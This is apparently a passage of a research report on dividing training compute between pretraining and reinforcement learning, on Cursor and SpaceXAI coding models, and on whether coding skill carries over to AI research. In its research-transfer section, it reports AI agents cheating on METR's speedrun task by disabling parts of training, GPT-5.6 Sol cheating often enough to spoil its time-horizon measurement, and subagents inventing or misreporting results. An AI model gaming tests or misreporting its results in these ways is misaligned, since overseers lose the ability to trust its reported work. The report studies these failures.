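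- **A limit on RL.** The joint law from chess has no ceiling for RL, so each tenfold step keeps adding the same number of points. In the theoretical model, RL approaches a limit set by pretraining. As it gets close, g falls towards zero, and so does the best RL share under the simple rule.
- **Frozen features.** RL in chess updates the whole model. In the theoretical model it can't change what pretraining learned, which makes the limit stricter than in a real network.

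The fine-tuning argument probably applies less to a leading developer. Patel and colleagues treat labels as free, but expert demonstrations of every step in a long engineering project are expensive. In the theoretical model, poor labels favour RL, and a developer that can't get good labels at a reasonable price is in a similar position.

The argument about a limit is more serious, because the chess runs have one too. Shen and colleagues ran RL on the smallest of the four models for long enough to estimate a ceiling for each of ten runs. The ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%, and lower pretraining loss was associated with higher ceilings. Developers who follow a law with no ceiling will therefore eventually use too much RL on a given base model. They can delay the problem by adding harder tasks, an option that neither study accounts for.

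The theoretical model does not give a usable percentage for pretraining, because its allocation results assume that the linear network makes 1,000 passes over the data. With fewer passes, the same pretraining would take less compute and the split would change.

### Dividing the RL budget

How much a given RL share achieves also depends on how the developer divides compute within RL. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of rollouts per problem rises with the sampling budget and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model, the number of problems and their difficulty. Hard problems benefit from more rollouts. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, going from 8 rollouts to 64 raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to 73%. With a small budget, though, 64 rollouts of one problem leave too little compute for the others. Khatri and colleagues found that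 the number per problem made little difference, but they kept the total number of rollouts per step fixed.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divide RL compute into generating rollouts, updating the model and computing rewards. They trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. When simple rules computed the rewards, the 3-billion-parameter model reached its highest training reward when about 72% of the compute went to updates. When a separate 7-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning steps, the best share for updates was about 44%, partly because the judge used some of the budget.

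The best setting also depended on the measure of success. Final-answer accuracy was usually highest with the most updates, while the quality of the reasoning, as judged by a model, was best at a middle setting. The best runs scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 problems. With a standard error of about 2 points, these differences are too small to show that one kind of reward is better.

These shares would not suit agents that use tools over many turns. In Gill and colleagues' customer-service run, generating rollouts took 89% of the compute. Raising the share for updates to 72% would require about 20 times as much training on the same rollouts, many of which would by then come from an outdated version of the model.

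### The distance to frontier runs

Shen and colleagues say that their numbers are not quantitative predictions for language models. Their largest chess runs used about 10²⁰ FLOP for RL, and the joint law extends the results only to a total of 10²¹ FLOP. Pretraining the language model for the mathematics check took slightly more than 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, roughly 100,000 times the RL compute of the largest chess runs, and the largest American models probably took more.

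The best RL share rose by 8 points between the 50-million and the 680-million-parameter model. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would be about 41% for a model with V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters. If RL approaches a ceiling first, as in the theoretical model, the best share could be well below that.

Pretraining may also keep improving models for longer on text than on chess, which would slow the shift towards RL. In chess, training on ten times as many tokens removes 79% of the part of the loss that comes from limited data. With the exponent that Shen and colleagues cite for language, it removes only 48%.

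Another difference is that Lichess provides chess puzzles for free, whereas a developer that buys coding tasks has to pay for them before dividing the rest of its budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The exact percentage still matters less than these uncertainties suggest. Suppose a developer gives RL 25% of its compute and the simple rule holds. If the best share is 10%, the developer needs 8% more compute than it would with the best split. If the best share is 41%, it needs 6% more. A wrong split wastes a lot of compute only if one stage has almost stopped improving the model, for example because the developer has run out of RL tasks that the model can learn from.

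## What happened when developers changed only the reinforcement learning, and when they changed the base model?

AI companies release new versions of their models every few months. Sometimes they do more RL on the same base model, and sometimes they replace the base model too. Comparing successive versions gives a rough idea of what each change adds to commercial coding agents, which are far larger than the models in controlled experiments on dividing a compute budget between pretraining and RL. The comparison is rough because companies also change their data, algorithms and tools between versions, and they report most of the published scores themselves.

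Cursor, the code-editor company, has documented its models in unusual detail. It released three coding models between February and May 2026: Composer 1.5, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. It then trained larger models with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, renamed when SpaceX acquired it).

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) tests the first three Composer models on Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Multilingual and CursorBench. SWE-bench Multilingual consists of real bug reports from repositories in several programming languages, and CursorBench uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers. The Composer 2.5 score comes from Build Fast with AI's review of the launch (2026), so it is less certain than the others.

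| Model | Base model | Main changes | CursorBench-3 | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 1 | Cursor's first base | | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | Same as Composer 1 | 20 times as much RL | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5 | New base, continued pretraining, new RL run | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 25 times as many synthetic tasks, new training methods | | 79.8% | |

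All the CursorBench scores in the table are from the benchmark's third version. Cursor keeps replacing the tasks with harder ones, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

### Composer 1.5: more RL on the same base

Of these releases, Composer 1.5 comes closest to testing RL alone. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company increased RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model and used more compute for post-training than for pretraining. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL had already used at least 5% as much compute as its pretraining.

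Composer's scores rose by 6 to 9 points. A 20-fold increase in RL compute is 1.3 tenfold steps, so each tenfold step added 4.8 points on CursorBench, 6.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 6.1 on Terminal-Bench. These gains are modest. OpenAI's early version of o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified with perhaps ten times as much RL compute, though OpenAI probably improved other things too. The 100% maximum can't explain Composer's smaller gains, because its scores were in the middle of the range, where progress is usually fastest.

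Cursor reports that performance on its internal benchmark was still climbing as RL continued, with the largest improvements on difficult tasks. This makes it less likely that Composer 1 had already learned most of what its training tasks could teach, as the models of Khatri and colleagues had near their ceiling.

Even in this comparison, the amount of RL is not the only difference. Composer 1.5 reasons before acting, and Cursor calls this reasoning critical to the model's intelligence. It also learned during RL to summarise its work when it runs out of context, so it can continue long tasks. Both abilities let the model use more inference compute on a problem, so some of the 6 to 9 points probably come from the model working longer.

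### Choosing a new base

For Composer 2, Cursor considered three open models as a base. It tested their knowledge of software libraries with questions that earlier Composer models had to look up. It also tested whether they could reconstruct a file after many edits, and computed their loss on its private code.

| Candidate | Library questions answered | Error in reconstructing files (lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code (lower is better) |
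| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, a Moonshot model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on two of the three tests, but Kimi was much better on knowledge of libraries and ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

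Cursor ignored the candidates' scores as coding agents. It had found these scores less useful for predicting the final model's performance, because RL can drastically change how well a model works over many steps. Cursor wanted a base with good knowledge and expected to add the agent's skills itself. This is one company's practical judgement, but its engineers had a strong incentive to get it right.

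### What Composer 2 gained, and from what

Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on mostly code. It used most of this compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter stage on sequences of 256,000 tokens, followed by brief supervised fine-tuning. Finally, it ran RL in environments that closely copied real Cursor sessions.

Cursor has said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The forum post *How to update if pre-training is dead* puts pretraining for the earlier Kimi K2 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If K2.5 took the same amount, Cursor used three times that, or about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is nearly as much as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. The true figure is probably higher, because K2.5 is a later version of K2 and likely had more training. But Cursor's training included continued pretraining,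 so three quarters is an upper limit on RL's share of the total compute.

Composer 2 scored 17.1 points higher than Composer 1.5 on CursorBench, 7.8 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual and 13.8 points higher on Terminal-Bench. The next table shows estimates of how much more RL the old base model would have needed for the same gains, if each tenfold increase in RL had kept adding points at the same rate as between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5.

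| Benchmark | Points per tenfold step of RL on the old base | Gain from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 | RL increase needed for that gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CursorBench-3 | 4.8 | 17.1 | 3,900x |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 6.9 | 7.8 | 13x |
| Terminal-Bench | 6.1 | 13.8 | 190x |

Composer 1.5's post-training already took more compute than pretraining its base model, so even a 13-fold increase would have tilted the budget heavily toward post-training, and the larger increases would have been infeasible. More RL of the same kind was clearly a poor alternative to what Cursor did, although the estimates are too rough to show how much RL would match the gain from a better base. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that Cursor might have steepened the old model's curve by training it on the new RL tasks.

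Without Cursor's training, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 47.3% on Terminal-Bench in Cursor's software, within a point of Composer 1.5 on both. On those two benchmarks, switching to the new base raised scores about as much as the 20-fold increase in RL on the old one. But the Kimi K2.5 in the comparison was a finished model that could already work as an agent, and Moonshot had probably used RL to get it there, so the gain can't be credited to pretraining alone.

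On CursorBench, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%, below even Composer 1. Cursor's training raised the score by 25.3 points. CursorBench tasks are also the most like real engineering work. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common versions of SWE-bench, and its description is only 390 characters long. In one CursorBench task, the agent gets a vague bug report and 954 logged chat responses, and has to write a program that counts how many responses contain the fault. Much research engineering also involves unclear instructions and a lot of data to sort through.

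It is less clear how much of the gain is general skill, because both models were tested in Cursor's own software, which Composer had been trained to use and Kimi had not. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual with its own set-up, which would reduce Composer 2's gain from 8.6 points to 0.7. The same comparison on Terminal-Bench reduces the gain from 14.4 points to 10.9. The difference in software could therefore explain nearly all of the gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, but its effect would have to be about three times as large to explain the gain on CursorBench.

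### A controlled test of continued pretraining

The step from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2 combines a new base, continued pretraining and a new RL run. To find out whether continued pretraining helps later RL, Cursor ran a smaller experiment on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model with 30 billion parameters:

1. It gave copies of the model a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining, with the amounts evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.
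2. It fine-tuned each copy on the same small dataset and measured the loss.
3. It put each copy through an identical RL run and compared the rewards after a fixed number of steps.

In Cursor's test, copies with a lower loss after fine-tuning got a higher reward in RL. This agrees with the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues. Cursor's test matters more for research engineering because its RL tasks were agentic coding.

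However, the test included only three models, which would line up in the expected order one time in six even if loss had no effect. The copies with more continued pretraining also used more compute in total, so the result can't show whether Cursor would have done better using that compute for RL. And the reward after a fixed number of steps is weak evidence of how high it could eventually go, because a model that starts ahead may only reach the same level sooner.

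Cursor reports that Composer 2's loss on the company's private code fell log-linearly during continued pretraining, and the Qwen test suggests that some of that improvement remained after RL. Neither result measures how many of Composer 2's points came from continued pretraining.

### Did RL widen the range of tasks Composer could solve?

Cursor checked whether Composer 2 showed the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k that Yue and colleagues had found, and did not see it. On held-out tasks, including some from CursorBench, both the average score and the best-of-k score rose throughout RL. *Composer 2 Technical Report* presents this as a sign that RL did more than make the model choose solutions it could already produce.

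Training differences could explain the disagreement. Composer 2 never trained on the same task twice, whereas Yue and colleagues trained their model repeatedly on the same 2,000 problems. Cursor also moved to harder tasks as training went on, judging difficulty by simple signs such as the number of turns and the amount of reasoning in earlier attempts. A model that keeps seeing new and harder problems has less chance to settle on a few familiar methods.

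The result doesn't show whether the abilities were new. A model can improve at a small k while getting worse at a large one, as happened with one of the models that Cheng and colleagues trained. A better best-of-k score can also come from making fewer careless mistakes on a long task. But for a developer who can make only a few attempts at each engineering task, solving a wider range of tasks in those attempts is an improvement whether or not the abilities are new.

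When training Composer 2, Cursor lowered the reward for rollouts that used many tokens, tool calls or turns, and the penalty for each extra unit of effort was largest on short tasks. The finished model's attempts were about as long as those of other models, so its gains over them can't come mainly from longer answers. Longer answers did account for much of the gain in early reasoning models.

### Composer 2.5: the same base again

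Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, so the difference in their scores comes from Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, the company used more and harder synthetic tasks and added hints about individual mistakes. Cursor says its own training made up 85% of the model's total compute.

By a rough estimate from these two shares, Cursor's training compute grew by a factor of only 1.9, while the number of synthetic tasks grew by a factor of 25. Cursor's training used 3 times as much compute as the base model's when the base accounted for a quarter of the total, and about 5.7 times as much when it accounted for 15%.

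On SWE-bench Multilingual, the score rose from 73.7% to 79.8%. If compute had been the only cause, this would be a gain of 22 points per tenfold increase in compute, about three times the rate of 6.9 points between Composer 1 and Composer 1.5. The estimate is sensitive to rounding. The rate would be 40 points if the base's share of Composer 2 was really 20%, and 16 points if it was 30%. All three rates are well above 6.9, even though gains usually get harder as a score approaches 100%.

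Extra compute alone probably didn't cause such a steep rise. The new tasks and training methods are a more likely cause, which fits Epoch AI's argument that developers have improved the returns to RL since o1 and o3. Alternatively, Cursor's first base model may have had little left to gain, while Kimi K2.5 had more. A developer could distinguish between these explanations by training the old base model on Composer 2.5's tasks.

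Continued pretraining may also have contributed. For this stage, Cursor replaced the AdamW optimiser, the algorithm that uses the computed errors to update the model's parameters, with Muon. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article on the release, says that Cursor again trained Kimi on a large dataset of code before RL, and lists the additional pretraining data as undisclosed. So the 85% can't be read as RL's share, and the 6.1-point gain must be attributed to Cursor's training as a whole.

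Some outside tests support the claim that the model is strong. The same article reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its coding agent index and first on a set of hard SWE-bench Pro tasks. An open base model and a large amount of specialised training were enough to compete with leading models on coding, at least in the months after that base model was released.

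### The larger model became Grok 4.5

When Cursor announced Composer 2.5, it was already working with SpaceXAI on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times as much total compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later put the figure at ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models. It also reported that the model was about as large as the leading Claude and GPT models, would handle tasks beyond coding, and would be released within weeks.

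That model is almost certainly Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported its launch on 8 July and quoted Elon Musk calling it an "Opus-class model", a reference to Anthropic's Claude Opus. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained it jointly, and that it was the first model Cursor had built for more than software engineering. The launch post doesn't repeat the claims about compute or training from scratch, so this identification is based on the partners, timing, size and broader purpose.

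If the tenfold increase is relative to Composer 2.5, the estimate for Kimi K2 implies a total of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

3 × 10²⁴ / 0.15 × 10 = 2 × 10²⁶

This is about 20 times what DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. The figure could easily be too low by a factor of two or more, because it depends on an uncertain estimate for Kimi K2.5 and uses the bottom of The Decoder's range. The Free Press Journal's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.5* reports that, according to the company, it used tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips and ran RL on hundreds of thousands of tasks. None of these numbers shows how the compute was divided between pretraining and RL.

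We can't tell from Grok 4.5 what the larger base model contributed, because almost everything else changed as well. Cursor broadened the data to include science problems, research papers and other office work. It also used groups of AI agents to build and test RL environments that even leading models failed at. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

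The training text included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, in which developers work with agents on real code. A model trained to predict this text can learn some of the agents' behavior before its own RL begins. Many of those agents had presumably been trained with RL, so some of this benefit may come from that earlier RL.

Most of the benchmark claims come from the two companies. According to SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 used an average of 15,954 output tokens per SWE-bench Pro task, about a quarter as many as Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. CursorBench would have helped compare Grok 4.5 with the Composer models, but Cursor left it out because an earlier copy of Cursor's code had accidentally got into the training data. Cursor could not tell how much this had helped the model.

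The larger model also costs users more. Grok 4.5 launched at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $0.50 and $2.50 for Composer 2.5. Cursor kept selling the smaller model and planned more models of that size. More RL on a small base remains attractive to a company with many users, even if a larger base produces a stronger model.

### Grok 4.6 kept the base and Grok 4.7 replaced it

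SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, five weeks after Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Grok 4.6 is now Live!* says the new model builds on Grok 4.5, and the technology site gmagazine reports that SpaceXAI kept the same base. gmagazine also reports that the score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, rose five points to 61. That put Grok 4.6 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

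Five points in five weeks is a large gain for a model with an unchanged base, but SpaceXAI doesn't credit it to RL alone. According to 9to5Mac, the company gave three causes: a longer supplemental training run, better engineering data, and more RL on coding and knowledge work. SiliconANGLE adds that the supplemental run used AI-generated data meant to improve reasoning, and that SpaceXAI used Grok 4.5 to improve the fine-tuning stage. Only the third cause is clearly RL. The label "post-training upgrade" doesn't show how much of Grok 4.6's extra training may have come before the RL stage.

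Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September with a new base model. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SpaceX credits Grok 4.7's performance to this base, and that the company also gave the model harder RL tasks and more time to work on them. Cursor says the new base is larger than Grok 4.6's. The RL run was also longer, with more weight on problems that take many hours.

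Cursor gives Grok 4.7 a score of 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench-3, but the tasks are different, so the scores don't show that Grok 4.7, the newer model, is worse. Deutscher reports that Grok 4.7 beat Claude Fable 5.1 on benchmarks of legal work and chip design, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, beat Grok 4.7 on chip design. These results show that combining a larger base with a longer RL run worked, but they don't show how much the larger base contributed.

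SpaceXAI released an improved model on its old base only six weeks before one on a larger base, so it was probably pretraining the new base while still improving the old one. It evidently did not regard further RL as a substitute for a better base. When the new base was ready, it also increased RL, a choice the chess results of Shen and colleagues would support.

### GPT-4.5 and the other leading models

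OpenAI ran something close to the opposite experiment with GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. The company scaled up pretraining but did little of the RL on reasoning that had produced o1. By Epoch AI's account, OpenAI then went back to a smaller model with more post-training for GPT-5, which suggests that a larger base was not enough by itself.

This is good evidence that a large base model without enough RL was a poor way to get a coding agent in 2025. It is much weaker evidence against large base models in general, because no model in the comparison had both GPT-4.5's base and GPT-5's RL. GPT-5 also came out later and could have benefited from better data and algorithms.

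With their 2026 models, developers seem to have returned to larger bases now that they have more experience with RL. Besides Grok 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Google's Gemini 3 reportedly have new or larger base models. A higher score for one of these models would not by itself show that pretraining caused the improvement. To separate the effects of pretraining and RL, one would need to know how much RL the model and its predecessor had, and whether the new model was also trained on better tasks.

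Time horizons are of limited help here. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are that long. A new base model or a longer RL run on the old one could therefore make a system much better at multi-day engineering work with little change in its measured time horizon.

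## Does training on coding tasks carry over to research?

AI agents now do most of the engineering in AI research well when a program can score the result, but they do much worse when someone has to judge the quality of the work. This pattern would make sense if RL on coding tasks carried over only to the parts of research that resemble coding. But the evidence for that explanation is indirect, because the models researchers have compared usually differ in pretraining as well as RL.

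### Which parts of research can a program check?

RL needs a reward, so it is easiest to apply to work that a program can score.

| Part of research | Available check | What the check can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeding up code | Time the program and run its tests | Shortcuts that help only in the test |
| Reproducing a result | Compare the output with the published number | Errors in the published result |
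| Debugging a training run | See whether the fault disappears | Faults that make the model worse without stopping the run |
| Designing an experiment | Score the outcome, if there is an agreed measure | Whether the question was worth asking |
| Judging whether a finding is sound | Ask experts, or wait for others to replicate it | Experts disagree, and replication can take months |

Most test suites for AI research use tasks that can be scored automatically. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main ones. METR's RE-Bench has seven research-engineering problems, and MLE-Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions. Two newer suites are closer to the work of AI developers. In PostTrainBench, an agent has a fixed time to improve small language models, which are then tested on question answering. In MLS-Bench, an agent has to improve the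 methods of existing machine-learning systems, and a program compares the result with what human experts achieved. MLR-Bench covers open-ended research on 201 topics, but a language model grades the papers.

People who build these suites and people who build RL environments both need a score that is easy to compute and repeatable. The suites therefore mostly measure the kind of work that RL can already train models to do, and a high score is weak evidence of ability in the rest of research.

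### Speeding up code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 sped up the code by about 3x on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

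Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it doesn't correspond to the speed-up of a real training run. Comparing models is more useful because they all do the same task.

METR tested agents on code with much less room for improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) describes the task as a small-scale version of pretraining. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR started its agents from the 78th record and gave each run a budget of $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster.

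METR also estimated what the same progress would cost in human labour, using interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates. Each further 1% gain takes very roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 in labour, so the 1.5% gain from Opus 4.8 would have cost about $3,750. METR (2026) uses the term "expenditure horizon" for the budget above which humans are more cost-effective than AI agents. The models it tested had horizons of $0 to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 for all the human work on the speedrun so far.

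The total speed-up so far is 33-fold, which equals about 350 successive improvements of 1%, at an average cost of about $700 each. The next 1% costs more than three times as much, because people have already found the easier improvements. This helps explain why agents can speed up Anthropic's code hugely and METR's hardly at all, though the two tests also used different models.

The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but he considered most of them parameter tweaks. The agents also tried to cheat, for instance by switching off parts of the training just before it finished. Someone had to check the results by hand, even though code speed is one of the easiest things in research to measure.

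AI agents did better in other attempts. By April 2026, the speedrun's records included four recent contributions credited to AI agents. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a report by the company Prime Intellect that agents running a large automated search beat its human baseline. METR's test didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5, so its low figures may be out of date.

### Reproducing results and debugging

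CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published study's results from its code and data. Anthropic writes that success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The task is close to the repository work that developers already use for RL, because the agent has to get someone else's software running and find the right number in the output, but doesn't have to design or write the experiment.

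The evidence on debugging is mostly anecdotal. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

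Anthropic counts this task among its most open-ended, meaning that the engineer could not specify the problem in advance. Claude's success rate on such tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Claude still had a clear test of success here, because the crashes stopped once the problem was fixed. A high success rate on such tasks therefore doesn't rule out poor results on research questions that lack a clear test. The success rates also depend on a Claude model's judgment of which sessions succeeded, and the mix of tasks changed over time.

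OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar evidence of better debugging. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. But over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's statistic treats a one-line clarification the same as a researcher finding the mistake and explaining how to fix it. It also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier, itself an AI agent, rated as uncertain. If tasks with no clear way to check the result were left out more often, the success rates for research as a whole would be lower than the published ones.

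### Designing experiments, with and without a score

In April 2026, Anthropic let a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, namely how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared their findings. Anthropic scored them by how much of a gap they closed:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

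The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 hours of combined working time, roughly ten times what two people work in a week.

This is strong evidence that agents can design useful experiments when they have a number to improve. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

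Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without such a number. They obtained the research questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, before either paper was public. One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a certain kind of model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

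For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 for its own token use, a budget for renting chips, and access to the web. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. They gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and wrote code to reproduce every result. The only technical fault they could not fix was a bug in OpenClaw, the software that ran them. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 surveyed collaborators expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve.

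The research decisions were much worse. The agent working on the detector considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both relied on small artificial or hand-picked datasets and finished with more than half of their token budget unused.

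GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, had many of the same failures when given the detector task. Sol did find a dataset with real changes over time, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out ideas and little on testing the best one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders also had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, and had spent much longer than six days on their own papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. The finding that these agents failed is still fairly secure, because the graders' main complaints were about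 basic reasoning and choice of data, and the AI reviewers found many of the same faults.

METR also concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, but it had no comparable test of open-ended research. It based this judgement on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities (METR, 2026). Its own measurement of Sol's 50% time horizon was unreliable because Sol cheated so often. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR made this judgement in June, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a newer evaluation, of Claude Opus 5.5, from September.

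### Can a model judge whether a finding is sound?

The agents in the two NeurIPS experiments were fairly good at checking individual results. Subagents, copies of the model that do part of the work, invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. In the detector run, a new experiment seemed to reverse the paper's conclusion, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

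The agents were much worse at deciding what the results meant for the project. Each agent could send its draft to a reviewer subagent that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human experts found later. But it mixed the most serious faults with minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of going back to design a better study.

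Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a model that reliably judges research could supply the reward for RL and drive quick progress. Their experiment can't show whether such a judge exists, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. That reviewer would also be useless for training, because if it rejects all the papers in a group of rollouts, every advantage is zero under GRPO. A graded score would avoid this problem, but RL will teach the model to write caveats if they raise the score as much as better experiments do.

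Human reviewers are a noisy source of rewards too. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again. The authors who graded the agents' papers knew the questions far better than most reviewers do. But grading this thoroughly takes days per paper, so a developer could not easily collect thousands of rewards this way.

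Anthropic measured a smaller kind of judgement, choosing what to do next, using 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models were given each session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the rest of the session, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5's proposal was judged better in 51% of cases in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's in 64% in April 2026.

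Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview also scored 20% there, it won about 42% of all 256 comparisons. The judge also knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have, so a choice known to have led to a detour was easy to beat. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because both models were tested on the same moments.

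### What carries over from coding

Researchers could test transfer directly by giving copies of one base model different amounts of RL on coding, then comparing them on research tasks that none had practised. Comparing Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, which share a base model, would roughly approximate this. None of the measurements above is such a test.

The results for Opus 4.8 are compatible with partial transfer. Chen and colleagues consider RL a major reason for the model's high coding scores, and the same skills were enough for the engineering in two research projects. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 had also used similar agent software to build and release an iPhone app. Skill at producing working software clearly did not bring enough research judgement. RL on coding may still have improved that judgement from an even lower level, and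 the experiment cannot rule this out because it included no comparison with a less trained version of the model.

Developers can also train on research tasks directly instead of relying on transfer. In August 2026, Meta released Muse Spark 1.2, an update focused on coding. Its announcement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, lists "auto-research" among the long tasks on which Meta trained the model extensively. This probably means a loop in which an agent repeatedly changes training code and keeps the changes that improve a measured result. Kirgis and colleagues describe Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, a public project from March 2026 that works this way. If Meta's tasks are similar, they extend RL to more research engineering but still depend on a fixed score.

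IT-Online adds that Muse Spark 1.2 plans its work, keeps a goal in view and compresses its context on long tasks. These skills are relevant to the failures in the NeurIPS experiments, some of which a program could detect:

| Failure | Could a program detect it? |
| --- | --- |
| Ignoring instructions, such as the page limit | Yes |
| Misusing time and money | Partly, since it can measure spending but not whether the money was well spent |
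| Continuing with a failing approach | Partly, if the project has a score |
| Responding to criticism without new ideas | No |
| Misjudging what makes a good paper | No |

RL could probably reduce the first two without any new way of judging research, because they also appear on tasks that already have automatic scores. On PostTrainBench, for example, the testers had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up.

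### Where better research judgement might come from

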